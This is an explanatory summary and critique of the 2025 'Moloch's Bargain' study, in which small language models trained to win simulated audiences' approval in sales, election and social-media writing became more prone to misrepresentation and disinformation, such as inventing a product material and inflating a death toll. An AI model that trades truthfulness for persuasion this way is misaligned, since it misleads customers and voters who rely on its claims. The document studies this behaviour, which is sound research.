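El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over an audience instead of a single user. Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, each with 8 billion parameters, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. The model wrote two versions of each item, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a second method, which the table below covers, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

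The researchers told the models to stay truthful and used a larger model, GPT-4o, to check messages about new items for false claims and other problems. A win rate of 50% would mean the audience liked the trained model no better than the original.

| Task and model | Win rate against the original | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
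| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In five of the six rows, the problem became more common. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Another wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people, although the death toll in the news article was "at least 78".

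The paper's headline numbers make the harms look more dramatic. Its abstract reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's increase from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. The increase is real, but most posts were still accurate. In sales, Qwen's 40% rise in misleading pitches amounts to about four more per thousand. The abstract also pairs some gains with harms from different runs, such as a 6.3% gain in sales and a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, which come from different training methods.

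The last row is an exception, because Llama won more readers while spreading less disinformation. Training for approval therefore doesn't always make a model less truthful. Llama was the less accurate of the two models before this training, and perhaps some of its errors were putting readers off. El and Zou compare the two training methods with each other and with the original models, but not with a model trained on randomly chosen messages, so it is hard to tell how much of the change comes from training to please an audience and how much from retraining of any kind.

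They checked one result with real people, who chose between pitches from the trained and original versions of Llama. The trained version won 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost exactly the rate predicted from simulated buyers. So, at least for sales pitches, a company could train a model on simulated customers and expect it to persuade real ones. The participants only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy. None of them received a product, so they couldn't find out whether it matched its description.

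The models in both simulations are far smaller than the leading models of 2026. A more capable model might more reliably follow an instruction to be truthful, or it might make misleading claims that are harder to detect. Neither experiment can show which effect would be larger.
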